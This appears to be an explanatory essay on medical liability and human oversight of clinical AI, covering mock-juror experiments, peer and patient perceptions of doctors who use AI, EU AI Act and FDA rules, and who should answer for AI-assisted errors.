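In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023), Dai says that doctors in the model overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them. In nearly certain cases, this happens only if the fee matters more to the doctor than the cost to the patient. Dai and Singh find that insurers could reduce this overuse by paying only when doctors follow the AI's recommendation. But that would also reward doctors for deferring to the AI when they have doubts.

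The model also implies that doctors may use an AI less when it is more accurate. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90% in the example, the 8% cut-off falls to 6%, because a doctor who harms a patient is then more likely to have gone against the AI. The patients affected lose nothing, since their doctors were already ignoring the AI's result.

Two further assumptions limit how well the model applies to hospitals. The first is that the standard plan protects the doctor completely, and the second is that she can avoid creating a record by not using AI. The radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues studied had no such choice, because the software analysed every scan. The model is also purely theoretical, so it shows how incentives could distort the use of AI but not how often they do.

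### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that disagreeing with an AI is legally risky. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists facing lawsuits. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed. In that case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

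Jurors had some reason to be harsher in that last case, since the AI's success suggests that the bleed was visible. But they also needed to know how often the AI raises false alarms. Suppose it flags 100 scans and only 10 show a bleed. If a radiologist rejects 91 of the flags and misses one bleed, 90 of those 91 rejections were correct, but the jury hears only about the miss.

When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. A hospital that measures its tool's error rates could therefore help its doctors in court as well as at work.

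In a follow-up study, 282 participants judged a case in which the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist still missed it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI misses something.

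One of the researchers, Grayson Baird, described the pressure on radiologists: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird expects this pressure to harm patients by leading to needless follow-up tests. The experiments measured jurors' opinions and did not test how radiologists behave. Real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice cases settle before trial.

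Jurors may care about what the AI recommended as well as whether the doctor followed it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues tested this in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), using the same kind of choice between two chemotherapy doses. They repeated a US experiment from 2020, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. In every version, the patient was harmed. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

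| What the doctor did | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted standard advice** | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| **Rejected standard advice** | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| **Accepted nonstandard advice** | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| **Rejected nonstandard advice** | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. She had gone against both the AI and normal practice, so the study can't show which counted against her more. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made no meaningful difference to her rating. This conflicts with the first rule in Dai and Singh's model, under which the doctor is liable for harm if she accepts such advice but not if she rejects it. If real courts judged as these participants did, doctors would have less reason to fear following unusual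 but sound AI advice than the model implies.

Even the lowest average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally found every choice defensible. But they were rating reasonableness, not reaching a verdict, and their answers date from 2023 and 2024.

### What colleagues think of a doctor who relies on AI

A doctor who follows the AI can avoid a lawsuit but still lose her colleagues' respect. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a doctor who prescribed a new drug for a patient with diabetes. Each clinician read one of three versions of the case.

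| How the doctor used generative AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Competence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Not at all** | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| **To check her own decision** | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| **As her main aid in deciding** | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The same clinicians rated generative AI as slightly useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7). They may have seen a doctor who relies on it as needing help. Patients may react similarly. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 US adults were less willing to make an appointment with a doctor described as using AI, even if she used it only for administration.

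This could lead doctors to consult AI privately and leave it out of their notes, so nobody could later check how it had influenced them. The stigma may have faded since Yang and colleagues ran their survey in August and September 2024, because far more clinicians now use AI. Their respondents were also volunteers from one health system, and only a small share of those invited took part.

### What oversight rules require

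Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

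These rules do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them shortly before then. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The stand-alone systems include AI for law enforcement and education, and the regulated products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

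In the United States, the main question for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is whether software counts as a medical device, and a 2016 law exempts some decision support software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exemption, so radiology tools remain devices. To qualify, other software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they do not have to rely primarily on them, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The exemption therefore gives companies a reason to make their software less opaque.

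The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It now intends to be lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions for exemption. Ambiguous cases should rarely qualify, because competent doctors would consider more than one option. But Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", so a company might present a disputed case as a clear one.

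Law firms give different accounts of how the FDA's new guidance treats automation bias. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says that the FDA removed automation bias and time pressure from its discussion of what counts as supporting a professional's decision. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says that the FDA still warns of automation bias and still regulates software for time-critical decisions. Both can be right if the FDA dropped these concerns from its discussion of decision support but kept them under the requirement for independent review.

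### Whether a right to override ensures real review

None of these rules guarantees that anyone reviews a particular result. Article 14 sets no minimum review time per case and no share of errors that the overseer must catch. The American breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed had less than three minutes per patient, and a legal right to override the AI would not have given them more time. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough either, since reviewers can miss errors they have the skill to spot.

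*The black box and the physician* (Desmoulin, 2024) explains that under European data protection law, a decision can count as fully automated if the human contribution is negligible. Fully automated decisions about people are lawful only in exceptional circumstances. If an official approves every score without looking at the file, the decisions may therefore still count as fully automated.

How often doctors override an AI system doesn't show whether they review its output properly. A doctor who never overrides it may have an excellent tool or may be approving everything without checking. A hospital could find out by mixing 50 past cases in which the AI was wrong into a training session without saying which they are. Her right to override protects patients if she catches 40 of them, but if she catches only 5, it mainly gives the hospital someone to blame when the AI is wrong.

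Patients seem to place great importance on a doctor's right to overrule AI. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports two West Health-Gallup surveys published in November 2026, one of 5,330 US adults and one of 1,007 clinicians. Among the adults, 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or overrule them. Only 9% wanted AI to decide without a doctor's review. For medical images, about as many were comfortable with AI deciding if a doctor could overrule it (53%) as with a doctor deciding with AI's help (52%).

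In the surveys, 56% of patients were comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could overrule, but only 36% of doctors thought that most of their patients would be. The first figure is a share of patients and the second is a share of doctors, so subtracting them doesn't give a meaningful gap between the two groups, as Thompson's article implies when it reports a 20-point difference. If every doctor had known the patient figure, 100% of them would have said "most". Still, the surveys suggest that many doctors underestimate their patients' openness to AI. While 89% of clinicians had used AI for work in the past year, only 20% had any formal training in it, which makes a doctor's power to overrule AI a weaker safeguard than patients may assume.

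People give more cautious answers when the question is worded differently. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (June 2026) found that 47% of adults were open to AI making a diagnosis if a human did a final review, 3% were open to AI doing so alone, and 41% were not open to it at all. A final review requires someone to look at every case, which a right to override does not. People who accept AI on condition of a final review have not agreed to a system in which a doctor could step in but seldom does.

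### A named person or the institution

Those who want a named professional to answer for each decision point out that a patient, defendant or family can question a person and demand reasons. A doctor must also explain a treatment's risks before the patient can agree to it. Berz would keep the bedside clinician legally accountable, and adds that a tool's good average results can hide systematic harm to minority groups.

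But a professional can justify only what she can know. A family doctor might see one patient with a transplanted kidney a year, so she would not learn from experience that the infection tool often misjudges these patients. The hospital that bought the tool could have tested it on hundreds of them. The hospital also decides how many patients she sees in a day, and therefore how much time she has to question each result.

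This is the main argument for moving responsibility to those who choose and test the system. The cancer specialists, neurologists and others whose views Desmoulin studied were much more concerned about training data and testing than about how an algorithm works internally, though they were all involved in AI projects and may not be typical. A hospital or developer can check the data and testing far more easily than a doctor can. If AI made some decisions alone, as Emanuel and colleagues recommend, there would be no doctor to hold responsible for them. Dai and Singh assume that the developer would then be liable.

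Shared responsibility can leave the patient with nobody to hold to account, because the hospital can blame the developer and the developer can blame the doctor. In England, the patient must prove that someone was negligent and that this caused the harm, often using records that the other side controls. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose such records. That would give hospitals good reason to record what the AI recommended, which version they were using and why the doctor disagreed, if they did.

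Responsibility could then depend on who was able to prevent the error. A doctor who ignored the hospital's warning about using the tool on transplant patients should answer for the error, but the hospital should answer for it if it never tested the tool on such patients. The social worker should have to explain why she treated a mother's missed appointments as neglect, but not why the county's score predicts foster placement, because she didn't choose that outcome.

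In an ambiguous case, a bad outcome may be nobody's fault. But if doctors expect to be blamed whenever they override the AI and turn out to be wrong, they will tend to follow it even when they have good reason not to. A hospital could reduce that pressure by promising to defend any doctor who recorded reasonable, checkable grounds for her decision at the time, whether she followed the AI or overrode it.
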